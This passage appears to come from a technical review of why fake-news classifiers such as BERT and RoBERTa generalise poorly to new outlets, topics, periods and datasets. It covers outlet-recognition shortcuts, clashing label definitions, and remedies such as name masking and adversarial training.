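An outlet's name can sway a language model's rating. A trained classifier can use the outlet's identity even if the name never appears, because it can infer the publisher from house style, bylines and leftover pieces of a web page. With projected labels, recognising the outlet is enough to predict an article's label, but this shortcut doesn't work for new outlets.

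### Why training favours the shortcut

As the BuzzFeed ratings showed, a program that only recognises outlets can agree with projected labels more often than a perfect fact-checker. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours recognising outlets over judging articles correctly. Recognition is also easier to learn, because an article's text shows the outlet's house style but is often not enough to establish whether the article is true.

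The ISOT dataset is an extreme case, since all its true articles come from Reuters. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and that 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Verma tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the name and the duplicates, but the F1 score of a logistic regression model that used single words and word pairs fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

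Verma then deleted the words the model weighted most heavily. The score was 0.960 without the top 100 words and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which come from website captions and picture credits. These habits of wording and formatting are so widespread in the text that no list of banned words will remove them. The model also needs few examples to learn them, scoring 0.933 after training on 543 articles.

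According to Verma, the problem arises because ISOT contains no pairs of articles from the same publisher in which one is true and the other false. Without such pairs, nothing in the data favours a rule about truth over a rule about publishers. Every dataset with projected labels also lacks such pairs, because all of an outlet's articles get the same label. But the more outlets such a dataset has with each label, the more styles a classifier has to memorise, and the more it gains from learning patterns that unreliable outlets share.

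### One corpus under three splits

Przybyła tested four classifiers on his corpus of 223 websites. He used each fifth of the documents in turn as the test set and changed only how he divided them. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. Always choosing the more common label would score 51%.

| Classifier | Random split | New topics | New outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.8 | 99.7 | 79.6 |
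| Counts of words and phrases | 99.1 | 98.9 | 70.8 |
| Style features | 92.7 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| Network that averages sentence scores | 89.9 | 89.2 | 82.5 |

BERT misclassified about one document in 400 on the random split and one in five on new outlets. The network that averages sentence scores ranked last on the random split but first on new outlets, so a researcher who chose the classifier with the best random-split score would have rejected the one that transferred best.

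The topic split hardly changed the results, because most outlets cover many topics and so still appeared in both the training and test sets. Przybyła used a program to sort the documents into 100 topics by their vocabulary, and kept each topic within one of the five parts. A newspaper's articles about cinema might be in the test set while its articles about crime and sport were in the training set, and a classifier that had learned the newspaper's style could still label the cinema articles correctly. The small losses therefore do not show that the classifiers can handle new topics from outlets they were not trained on. A split by date can have the same weakness. When Verma trained on older ISOT articles and tested on newer ones, the scores barely fell, because Reuters had kept its house style.

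One weakness of the results for new outlets is that only 18 of the websites are credible, so each test set contained just three or four of them. A different choice of test websites could easily have changed the order of the three best classifiers, which are within three points of one another. Chance is a much less likely explanation for BERT's loss of 20 points.

Przybyła believed he was the first to measure this effect, but there were earlier signs of it. The classifier Rashkin and colleagues built in 2017 did much worse on outlets absent from its training data. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) describes a 2019 study in which Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues found that combining projected labels with detailed text features can lead a classifier to predict the source instead of propaganda. They recommended testing only on outlets absent from training.

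### Tests with the names removed

If classifiers relied mainly on outlets' names, deleting those names should close most of the performance gap between familiar and new outlets. In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) removed 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites, such as "CNNPolitics", before testing five published classifiers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fake article a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

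On articles from NELA-GT-2018, a neural network that used common words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.97 on a random split and 0.72 on new outlets. Bozarth and Budak suspect that it relied on outlets' writing conventions, such as The New York Times's use of "Mr." for the president. The AUC of a classifier limited to style and psychological vocabulary fell less, from 0.80 to 0.73, although it was tested on a different collection of articles about the 2016 US election. This classifier had fewer ways to recognise outlets, which would explain both its lower score on familiar outlets and its smaller drop on new ones.

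The shortcut also affects classifiers that use other kinds of input. Bozarth and Budak tested a classifier that uses the code of web pages. Its accuracy was 0.75 on new outlets, compared with the 0.86 its developers had reported. Results changed less between the tests for two classifiers that used records of who shared or liked each article. One of the two also used text.

The clearest comparison concerns political leaning rather than credibility. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. The website AllSides had rated each article left, centre or right. They deleted the names of authors and outlets, then tested BERT twice on the same 1,200 articles, once after training it on other articles from the same outlets and once after training it only on articles from different outlets. Accuracy was 79.8% with the same outlets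 and 36.8% with different ones, below the 41.7% from always choosing the most common label. The same-outlet training set was about a sixth larger, but that is unlikely to explain a 43-point difference.

The shortcut still worked even though these labels were not projected, because only 3.1% of the articles had a different rating from their outlet. Labelling articles individually helps against the shortcut only if the labels often differ within an outlet.

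Baly and colleagues also trained BERT to identify the outlet that published each article. It was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% for always guessing the most common outlet, so the text still contained many clues to the outlet after the names were deleted.

### What shuffled labels prove

BERT can name outlets, and Zhou and colleagues measured how much this ability helps a reliability classifier. They used articles from NELA-GT-2018, half labelled reliable and half unreliable. They trained a logistic regression model on headlines, and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on headlines alone and on headlines with the articles.

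They tested each classifier on a random split and on new outlets. Then they returned to the random split but shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that a respected newspaper could become "unreliable" and a hoax site "reliable". All the articles from one outlet still had the same label. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Classifier and input | Random split | New outlets | Random split, shuffled labels |
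|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.5 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

After the shuffle, an outlet's reliability no longer helps to predict its label, so RoBERTa's 95.0% must come from recognising outlets. This proves that RoBERTa can reach nearly its original 96.9% by memorising outlets, but not that it did so with the real labels. The drop to 80.4% on new outlets is the evidence that it did.

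RoBERTa scored 30 points above chance even on outlets it could not have memorised, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models bypass the real task and just memorise the outlets.

A rough calculation combines the two abilities. Suppose that a classifier recognises the outlet for a share r of the articles and guesses the rest. With shuffled labels, its accuracy is

r + 0.5 × (1 − r)

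For RoBERTa with the full articles, an accuracy of 0.950 gives r = 0.90. With the real labels, it does not have to guess the remaining 10%, because it can judge them as well as it judges articles from new outlets. Its accuracy should then be

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.804 = 0.98

The actual figure was 0.97. The same calculation predicts 85% for RoBERTa with headlines alone, which scored 85%, and 78% for logistic regression, which scored 77%. Memorising outlets, together with a weaker skill that transfers to new ones, is enough to account for all three scores on the random split.

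The figures for new outlets are averages over five random divisions of the outlets. For RoBERTa with full articles, the standard deviation was 11.9 points. Accuracy was above 90% on the best division and below 60% on the worst, so a test on a single set of new outlets can greatly overstate or understate accuracy.

### New outlets that resemble old ones

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the spread came from differences in how closely the test outlets resembled the training outlets. The researchers averaged the lists of numbers into which RoBERTa converts each outlet's articles, measured the distances between outlets, and calculated a ratio for every test outlet with at least 100 articles:

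similarity ratio = distance to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label / distance to the nearest training outlet with the same label

If a new hoax site is 2 units from the nearest unreliable outlet in the training set and 6 units from the nearest reliable one, its ratio is 6/2 = 3. A ratio below 1 would mean that the nearest outlet was reliable.

The ten test outlets on which RoBERTa was most accurate had an average ratio of 11.6, compared with 5.8 for the ten on which it was least accurate. Three other ways of measuring distance gave the same pattern. This fits the idea that a new outlet tends to receive the rating of the outlets it most resembles. A new hoax site would then be easier to catch if it copied the style of older ones than if it took a fresh approach. Zhou and colleagues expect newly founded unreliable sites to differ from older ones, and warn that accuracy on them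 may be near the lower end of the range.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because the distances come from a model trained to separate the two labels. This training moves outlets that receive the same rating closer together, so outlets that RoBERTa rates correctly will tend to have high ratios automatically. Distances from a model not trained on the labels would be a fairer test. Also, the average ratio was well above 1 even for the ten worst outlets, so at least some of them were closest to an outlet with the correct label and still caused many errors.

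### Why rating more articles does not solve the problem

Errors on single articles would matter less if they cancelled out over an outlet's whole output. Suppose that a classifier is right about 80% of articles, that its errors are independent, and that an outlet's rating is the majority verdict on 25 articles. The probability that at least 13 of the verdicts are right is

Σₖ C(25, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.9996, with k running from 13 to 25

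where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles out of 25. Many outlets in the news collections have hundreds or thousands of articles, so almost every rating should be right.

Zhou and colleagues rated each new outlet by RoBERTa's majority verdict on its articles, which was correct for only 85.1% of outlets. Always giving the more common label would have been correct for 69.3%, so RoBERTa avoided only about half of that rule's errors. RoBERTa was less accurate for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, but it also misrated many with more than 1,000.

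The errors must therefore cluster by outlet. If RoBERTa misclassifies an unreliable outlet because its style resembles a reliable newspaper's, it will misclassify most of that outlet's articles, and adding more of them will not help. Adding the full text to the headline raised accuracy on articles from 70.4% to 80.4% but did not improve accuracy on outlets, which was 87.8% with headlines alone and 85.1% with the full text. That difference is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 8 to 10 points.

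One website in Przybyła's corpus shows how such a cluster can arise. Before It's News lets anonymous users post material, and much of it reads more like a discussion forum than a news site. Its 3,303 documents made up about 6% of the corpus's non-credible material. The style classifier gave them an average score on the credible side of the cut-off, although the site also published stories such as "Worker Says Nanobot Mosquito Killed Woman!" Clustering is rarely complete, however, and scores within each large outlet varied widely.

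Clustered errors also mean that a test set contains less information than its size suggests. A standard formula estimates how many independent examples it is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of articles, m is the number per outlet, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two articles from the same outlet. The test set that Baly and colleagues used for political leaning had 12 outlets with 100 articles each. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,200 articles would measure accuracy about as precisely as 1,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 24, independent articles. That many articles are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 37% from one of 80%, but far too few to rank two methods that differ by a few percentage points. To make such a test more precise, researchers need to add outlets rather than more articles from the same ones.

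### The smaller drop in misinfo-general

Verhoeven and colleagues found a milder effect in misinfo-general. DeBERTa's MCC was 0.48 on familiar outlets and 0.37 on new ones. To compare this with RoBERTa's results, the accuracies have to be on the same scale. When the two classes are equally large and the errors fall evenly between them,

MCC = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this formula, RoBERTa's MCC fell from about 0.94 to 0.61. DeBERTa's fell much less, but this doesn't show that it generalises better, because it had gained less from familiar outlets and also did worse than RoBERTa on new ones. Part of the difference in MCC levels could also come from the labels, since misinfo-general can count outlets with mixed factual reporting as reliable, which makes the two classes harder to separate.

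DeBERTa probably gained less because it was worse at recognising outlets. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained a model to identify each article's publisher, its MCC was only 0.18. The BERT model that identified 80.1% of publishers correctly chose among 73 outlets, while misinfo-general has 488. The contrast is still large, and three differences between the studies could help to explain it.

Masking outlets' names in misinfo-general is the most obvious explanation, but can be only a small part of it. Baly and colleagues also removed names, as did Bozarth and Budak, and their classifiers still did far worse on new outlets. Removing near duplicates may have mattered more, because it would have cut many articles made up largely of an outlet's standard phrases.

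There is better evidence that the variety of publishers matters, because Verhoeven and colleagues tested it directly. When they kept only one publisher per class in the training data, MCC dropped by 0.5 on average. A classifier trained on two publishers can succeed by telling those two apart, as with Reuters in ISOT, but it cannot learn from them which differences matter elsewhere.

Studies of political leaning suggest the same. In *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023), which used 389 outlets, BERT's accuracy fell from 74.9% on a random split to 51.6% on new outlets, a loss of 23 points, compared with 43 in the collection of 73 outlets. The two collections differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Even in the collection of 1,390 outlets that Bozarth and Budak assembled on the 2016 election, the network based on words and word pairs was clearly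 better on familiar outlets than on new ones.

The third difference is how much of each model the researchers trained. Verhoeven and colleagues kept most of DeBERTa's weights fixed, so training could only change how the model combined properties of the text it already represented. Baly and colleagues trained all 110 million of BERT's weights, which gave it much more capacity to learn the quirks of individual outlets. If the model that identified publishers in misinfo-general also had mostly fixed weights, it reached its MCC of 0.18 under that restriction, and a fully trained model might recognise many more outlets from the same text.

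More flexible models sometimes transfer better than simpler ones. RoBERTa did better than logistic regression on new outlets, and BERT did better than word counts in Przybyła's corpus. But in ISOT, Verma found that a compact version of BERT beat the simpler models on a random split, while its performance fell more than theirs when the subject categories changed. A larger model can learn more of what unreliable outlets have in common, but if the data contain too few outlets to show those shared features, the model uses its extra capacity to recognise publishers.

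Training all of DeBERTa's weights on misinfo-general, with and without the masking and with different numbers of outlets, would separate the three explanations. If the gap between familiar and new outlets widened to the size that Zhou and colleagues found, the fixed weights would have been keeping the model from using the shortcut. If the gap stayed small, the masking and the variety of outlets would explain it.

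## Why accuracy falls on new topics, political leanings and datasets

A classifier can also lose accuracy on outlets in its training data, for example when a newspaper starts to cover a pandemic, a website changes owners, or a researcher tests the classifier on a dataset whose makers defined fake news differently. Better training could help with only some of these changes.

### Three ways the data can change

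Let x stand for an article's features and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, split it into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x)

Here p(x) describes which articles occur and how often, and p(y | x) is the probability of a label for an article with features x. Splitting the distribution the other way, into p(x | y) × p(y), brings out the class proportions p(y). The data can therefore change in three ways:

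- Different inputs: p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. In 2020, for example, reliable and unreliable outlets alike began to write about lockdowns.
- Different class proportions: p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. During an election campaign, unreliable outlets may publish more articles without changing how they write.
- A different relation between input and label: p(y | x) changes. A website's new owners may publish invented stories in its old house style, or a rater may decide that satire no longer counts as unreliable.

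Horne and colleagues expect the most common change in news to be in the input. A change in the relation between input and label would mean that unreliable outlets had taken up proper journalism, or that reliable ones had abandoned it. But this relation also changes whenever the labels follow a new rule, even if no outlet behaves differently.

A change in class proportions alters what the same evidence means. If the share of unreliable articles moves from p to q, the odds that a given article is unreliable become

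new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

In the misinfo-general dataset, unreliable outlets published 36% of the 2020 articles about US federal elections but 14% of those about entertainment and sport. If an article has a 50% probability of coming from an unreliable outlet at the first proportion, and only the proportion changes, its odds at the second are (0.14/0.86) / (0.36/0.64) = 0.29, a probability of 22%. In practice, sports articles also look different from election articles, so most moves to a new setting combine several changes.

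### Holding back one kind of article

Verhoeven and colleagues used the misinfo-general dataset to test several differences between training and test articles separately. They trained DeBERTa without one kind of article, then compared its MCC on that kind with its MCC on articles like those in training. They ran most tests once for each of the dataset's six years and averaged the results.

| Held back for testing | MCC on articles like those in training | MCC on held-back articles | Change |
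|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 articles | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| "Questionable" outlets | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

For the COVID-19 test, the researchers held back every article from 2020 to 2022 that contained a related keyword, such as "lockdown" or "mask", and trained on the rest. Accuracy did not fall, and they suggest this is because established outlets wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. The test was also fairly easy, because many articles that contain a word like "mask" are not mainly about the disease, and the same outlets could appear in both the training and test sets, as in Przybyła's topic split. The result doesn't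 show that DeBERTa could tell true claims about a new disease from false ones.

Bozarth and Budak found similar stability around the 2016 US election. They trained five classifiers on articles published before a debate, a nomination or a scandal, and tested them on articles from the next three, five or seven days. Four of the classifiers made about as many errors as they did after randomly chosen dates. The fifth, which used only records of who had liked or shared each article, flagged credible articles as fake 10 percentage points more often after scandals. This may be because scandals changed what readers shared more than how reporters wrote.

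For the topic test, a program grouped each year's articles into ten topics, and Verhoeven and colleagues held back the smallest topics, which together made up about a fifth of the articles. In 2020 these were US local politics, crime, conflict and the Biden administration. The training topics included federal elections and international affairs, so the held-back topics were closely related to topics in the training data. A move to a more distant subject could reduce performance by more than 0.08.

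Political leaning mattered much more. The researchers trained on centrist outlets and one political side, then tested on the other side. Every test outlet was therefore new, and a separate test had found a loss of about 0.10 from new outlets alone. Subtracting that leaves an unexplained loss of roughly 0.09 on left-leaning outlets and 0.27 on right-leaning ones.

Class proportions probably explain part of the remainder. Unreliable outlets in the collection lean right far more often than left, so leaving right-leaning outlets out of training removes many of the examples of unreliable news. The researchers aimed for similar class proportions in every split, but their scores imply that the proportions differed. When they trained on the centre and the left, the F1 scores on similar articles were 0.95 for the reliable class and 0.58 for the unreliable class. Those scores are possible only if 6–15%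 of the articles were unreliable. Among the right-leaning test articles, the share was probably more than half. A classifier trained where unreliable articles are rare will tend to predict that label too seldom. Repeating the test with equal class proportions in the training and test sets would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from political leaning itself.

Missing examples may not be the whole explanation. In *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021), models learned to sort articles into categories that included left-leaning and right-leaning news. All of them had trouble with right-leaning articles from 2019, even though the training data included earlier ones.

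The two remaining tests each left one type of unreliable outlet out of the training data. MBFC calls an outlet "questionable" if it shows extreme bias or publishes propaganda, and it has a separate category for conspiracy and pseudoscience sites. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable outlets are harder to recognise because they imitate reliable ones, while conspiracy sites write about subjects of their own. Another possible explanation is that questionable outlets supply about two-thirds of the unreliable articles, so without them DeBERTa had only about a third of the unreliable articles to learn from.

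### Whether classifiers age

Researchers disagree about how quickly accuracy declines after training. Some of their tests used the same outlets throughout, but others may have changed the outlets as well as the dates.

Horne and colleagues studied how a classifier's performance changes over time, using about 158,500 articles from 16 mainstream, 16 unreliable and 16 biased outlets in NELA-GT-2018. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on articles from the first two weeks of February 2018 and tested it on articles from the same outlets in each later week. Over 38 weeks, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for mainstream against unreliable outlets and from 0.87 to 0.83 for mainstream against biased outlets. The researchers called this decline slower than expected, although Verhoeven and colleagues cite the study as evidence that performance degrades quickly. AUC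 fell faster, from 0.94 to 0.74, when the classifier used only style features, the strongest group in the full mixture.

The team then repeated the test 50 times with ten randomly chosen outlets left out of training. On these outlets, the average AUC for unreliable news started lower, at 0.86, but declined less over the following months. This suggests that performance declines partly because what a classifier learns about particular outlets goes out of date. It has learned nothing specific to the outlets left out of training, so its performance on them declines less.

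Bozarth and Budak chose ten random dates in each of two collections, trained classifiers on the articles published before each date and tested them on those published after it. The two classifiers that relied on words or word vectors did worse than on a random split. The classifier limited to style and psychological vocabulary did not, with an AUC of 0.82 on later election articles and 0.80 on the random split. Changes in vocabulary are a more likely reason for the other two classifiers' losses than new outlets. The researchers do not report keeping the outlets constant, and some probably appeared only after the chosen date, since half of those in the election collection had 13 articles or fewer. But new outlets cannot have dominated the test, because the style classifier's AUC had fallen by 0.07 when it was tested on new outlets and did not fall here.

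Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018, tested it on each month of 2019, and saw no clear trend in any of five runs. It is unclear from their paper whether the test outlets had appeared in training. If many were new, that would help explain the result, because Horne's team found a slower decline on new outlets.

An early loss could also have gone unnoticed, because every month compared came after the training period. *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) reports such a loss for a text-based classifier tested on celebrity news from GossipCop, which got worse in the first few weeks after training and was then fairly stable from week 5 to week 25. Sharing patterns may stay useful for longer than text. In *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019), the performance of a model based on how stories spread declined only after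 180 days, and only slightly.

The test on other years in misinfo-general used only outlets that DeBERTa had seen in training. Scores fell by 0.13 on average, but the fall did not grow steadily with the gap in time. The version trained on 2020 scored 0.47 on articles from 2020 and 2021, and 0.45 on those from 2022. The worst results all came from testing on 2017, where versions trained on later years scored between 0.26 and 0.34. The 2017 collection shares few outlets with the later ones, so restricting the test to shared outlets leaves an unusual selection with different class proportions. Verhoeven and colleagues also suspect that the fall is due more to differences between the yearly collections than to changes in the outlets' style.

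When the outlets stay the same, accuracy seems to decline slowly over a year or two, at least for news from before language models were commonly used for writing.

Dates can also inflate a score. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021), a classifier that saw only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which roughly indicate when it was posted, matched the best published results on Twitter16, a common test collection. Testing only on tweets from a later period than the training tweets would remove this shortcut.

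### From one dataset to another

Moving to another dataset can change the outlets, the inputs, the class proportions and the meaning of the labels at once. In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy and Koulouri (2022) tried to limit these differences by using four collections of political news from around the 2016 US election, two of them from Kaggle, a website for sharing data. They combined six learning methods with five kinds of features, including word counts, BERT and 34 measurements of style, to make 30 classifiers. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy.

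| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Kaggle competition | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| FakeNewsNet (422 articles) | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hoy and Koulouri describe accuracy drops of around 50% on new datasets. One reason is that models can learn words specific to one dataset. In the ISOT dataset, the strongest sign of a real article was the word "Reuters". Measures of writing style gave more consistent results across datasets than words did, but they also transferred poorly.

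The score of 0.36 needs another explanation, because guessing would give about 0.50. A classifier does much worse than chance only when the pattern it has learned is reversed in the test data. The researchers found that "Hillary", "2016" and "October" were signs of fake news in Fake or Real but of real news in the competition data. They attribute the reversal to bias in the datasets.

A simpler possibility is that the researchers read the competition's labels the wrong way round. They state that 0 means fake and 1 means true, but the data description copied in the GitHub project *fake news* and The Python Code's *Code for Fake News Detection in Python Tutorial* both give 1 as unreliable and 0 as reliable. The researchers' word lists fit this explanation, since they include "Mr", "Ms" and "York" as signs of fake news, although these words are typical of The New York Times.

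If the labels were reversed, an accuracy of a in these tests is really 1 − a. Suppose the classifiers trained on the competition data scored 0.50 on FakeNewsNet, where even classifiers trained on it learned almost nothing. Their average on ISOT and Fake or Real would then be (3 × 0.36 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.29, or 0.71 after correction. That would still be a large drop from 0.90, but much better than guessing. The other averages would change too, because each includes a test on the competition data.

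A low score on another dataset can also mean that the dataset is hard. When trained and tested on random splits of the same collection, one of Bozarth and Budak's classifiers had an AUC of 0.96 on general news from NELA-GT-2018 but 0.78 on articles about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The second collection is probably harder because reliable and unreliable outlets were writing about the same two people. A fair measure of transfer therefore compares a classifier trained on another dataset with one trained on examples from the test dataset.

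Systems that verify rumours on social media have the same problem, although published systems often exceed 90% accuracy. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022) tested leading systems across topics and periods in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, and collected a new set of rumours about COVID-19. Verhoeven and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that performance within one dataset vastly overestimates performance on other datasets or periods.

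This result is compatible with the finding that COVID-19 did not lower accuracy in misinfo-general, because the labels apply to different things. Each rumour has its own label, so a new subject brings new claims to judge, whereas a familiar outlet in misinfo-general keeps its label whatever it writes about.

### When "fake" has more than one meaning

Even a perfect classifier loses accuracy if the test data were labelled using a different definition of fake news from the training data. *Higher Ground* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) compared five lists of fake news sites that researchers had used to study the 2016 election. Only 5.7% of the sites appeared on all five lists, and close to half appeared on just one. Depending on the list, the share of news links in tweets about Clinton and Trump that led to fake news sites ranged from 2% to 40%, mainly because some definitions included outlets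 that mix true and false reporting.

Suppose that a classifier reproduces the 2% definition perfectly, and a researcher tests it against the 40% definition on the same tweets. The definitions disagree about at least 40 − 2 = 38% of the tweets, so accuracy cannot exceed 62%. The highest possible MCC is

√[(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.98)] = 0.17

The classifier would need examples labelled under the new definition to exceed these limits. A larger model or more training data of the same kind would not help, because the classifier already makes no errors under the definition it learned.

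Most pairs of datasets differ less than this, but they often differ in what they include. Some count satire as misinformation and others exclude it, and they also treat outlets with a "mixed" factual rating differently. If two sets of labelling rules give different labels to 10% of the test articles, a classifier that has learned one set perfectly will be 90% accurate when scored against the other.

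The lists also differ in which outlets they include. Bozarth and colleagues observed that list makers tend to add popular sites and outright fabricators early, and less popular sites and clickbait later. If a classifier is trained on an early list and tested on a dataset based on a later one, the test data will therefore contain different kinds of outlet, even if both lists use the same definition.

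Researchers could separate these causes by applying both sets of rules to the same sample of articles. The share of articles that receive different labels is the drop in accuracy to expect from the definitions alone. Any further drop comes from other differences between the datasets or from the classifier's weaknesses.

### Other subject areas and languages

Accuracy also falls when a classifier trained on political news is tested on celebrity news, or the reverse, but by different amounts. Hoy and Koulouri review an experiment in which Gautam and Jerripothula used 490 articles on each subject. The classifier trained on political news was 95% accurate on that subject, but its accuracy fell by 39% on celebrity news. The classifier trained on celebrity news was 78% accurate on that subject, and its accuracy fell by 8% on political news. The celebrity classifier had less accuracy to lose, so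 its smaller loss does not mean that celebrity news is better training material.

A larger experiment in the same review, by Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. It used ISOT and a broader collection of 79,548 articles that also covers health, sport and entertainment. Accuracy exceeded 90% when the training and test articles came from the same collection. It fell by about 25% when classifiers trained on ISOT were tested on the broader collection, and by about 15% in the other direction. The broader collection's wider coverage may explain the smaller loss, but ISOT's reliance on Reuters would also make a classifier trained on it transfer badly. Hoy and Koulouri add that the broader collection may contain some of ISOT's articles, in which case the 15% figure would understate the loss on new articles.

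Politics seems to be a hard subject for classifiers in general. When Zhou and colleagues examined RoBERTa's predictions for new outlets, the headlines it classified correctly often contained words about sport, while its errors were mostly in political news. Class proportions could contribute to this. If most sports articles come from reliable outlets, as they do in misinfo-general, a classifier can do well on them by labelling nearly all of them reliable.

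Moving to another language changes the inputs much more. A classifier that counts English words will match almost nothing in a Turkish article except names and numbers. A multilingual model can represent both languages in a similar way, and sentence length and punctuation can still be measured, but their typical values may differ between countries. Verhoeven and colleagues cite three studies, published from 2020 to 2023, that found lower performance on unfamiliar cultures or languages. Their dataset is entirely in English, so it cannot test this. They expect transfer between cultures to be difficult because DeBERTa already failed to transfer between political groups that share a language but differ in norms and values.

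In most comparisons between languages, the country, the outlets and often the raters also change. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could translate a set of test articles and compare a classifier's predictions on the originals and the translations. The labels would stay the same, so any drop in accuracy would have to come from the change of wording.

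## Training methods meant to improve transfer

Methods meant to improve transfer change the training data, the loss function, the features or the labels. Many papers report gains, but a gain means little if the test articles did not differ from the training articles in the relevant way. A classifier can work on articles from a new year and still fail on new outlets. A gain is also doubtful if the researchers used the test data to choose the method's settings. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026) runs separate tests with and without training data from the target subject area.

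### Masking names and isolating their effect

Names are an obvious target for these methods because what they predict can change quickly. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) examined posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Only 29 posts from 2010 to 2017 mentioned Donald Trump, and 97% of them were real. In 2018, 33% of the posts that mentioned him were real. A classifier trained on the earlier posts would associate his name with real news.

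The simplest remedy is to mask names, but deleting them leaves an outlet's style in place, as Baly and colleagues found with political leaning. Zhu's team instead trained two networks together. One receives only the names of people, places and organisations and produces a score r_E. The other receives the whole text and produces r_P. Training fits their combined prediction:

P(fake) = σ(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E)

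Here σ squeezes the sum into a probability, as in logistic regression. After training, the researchers discard the name network and use σ(r_P) alone.

For a true post about the footballer Lionel Messi with r_P = 0, the text network alone gives a 0.50 probability that the post is fake, an error of 0.50. If the name network has already learned that posts about Messi tend to be true, with r_E = −2, the combined probability is σ(−0.4) = 0.40. This smaller error produces a smaller correction to the text network, which makes it less likely to learn the name itself. The protection is partial because the text network still receives the names. The team also deleted or masked some words and names at random during training.

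On 2018 data, the method raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.760 to 0.771 on Weibo and from 0.787 to 0.797 on GossipCop. Across five classifiers and both datasets, the gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.026. The paper compares the complete method only with the unmodified classifiers, so random masking could account for part of these gains.

This test covered a later period but no new outlets. The validation data, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, also came from 2018, and a real system would not have labelled examples from the future. A second test avoids this problem because it used ten months of posts from 2021. Macro-F1 rose there too, by a relative 0.6% to 2.6%.

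### Penalising clues to the outlet

Adversarial training is meant to remove a whole kind of information rather than a list of names. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) describes an early example, the Event Adversarial Neural Network (EANN), which discourages a classifier from relying on features tied to particular events. Baly and colleagues applied the same idea to predicting political leaning, but discouraged reliance on features tied to particular outlets.

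Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each article into a list of numbers, a label classifier uses the numbers to predict the article's leaning, and an outlet classifier uses them to guess the publisher. The encoder's training minimises

loss = label loss − λ × outlet loss

The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the outlet classifier does badly. The outlet classifier must still be trained to reduce its own errors, or the encoder would only learn features that a weak classifier can't use to identify the outlet. A technique called gradient reversal updates the outlet classifier's weights as usual, but multiplies the gradient passed back to the encoder by −λ.

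Suppose increasing one of the encoder's weights would reduce the label loss at a rate of 0.5 and the outlet loss at a rate of 2. With λ = 0.1, the total loss changes at a rate of −0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.3, so training increases the weight. With λ = 0.5, the rate is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = +0.5, so training decreases it. With the larger λ, the encoder therefore loses a pattern that helps predict the label, because that pattern also reveals too much about the outlet.

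With projected labels, adversarial training cannot remove all information about the outlet without also removing all information about the label. The best λ therefore leaves some outlet information in place, and researchers can only find it by testing on outlets kept out of training. Baly's team did this with 46 outlets for training, 15 others for validation and 12 more for testing. They describe adversarial training as quite helpful on the new outlets, though 12 outlets are too few to measure a modest gain precisely.

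Later tests of EANN gave mixed results. In *MDFEND*, Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested a text-only version on Weibo posts from nine subject areas, all of which were in the training data. It scored an F1 of 0.898, against 0.880 for BERT. Zhu and colleagues trained EANN to remove information about publication year and tested it on posts from 2018. Its macro-F1 on Weibo was 0.716, below BERT's 0.760, but on GossipCop it scored slightly higher than BERT, with 0.793 against 0.787. EANN had a simpler text network than BERT, so neither study isolates the effect of the adversarial part.

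### Changing the distances between articles

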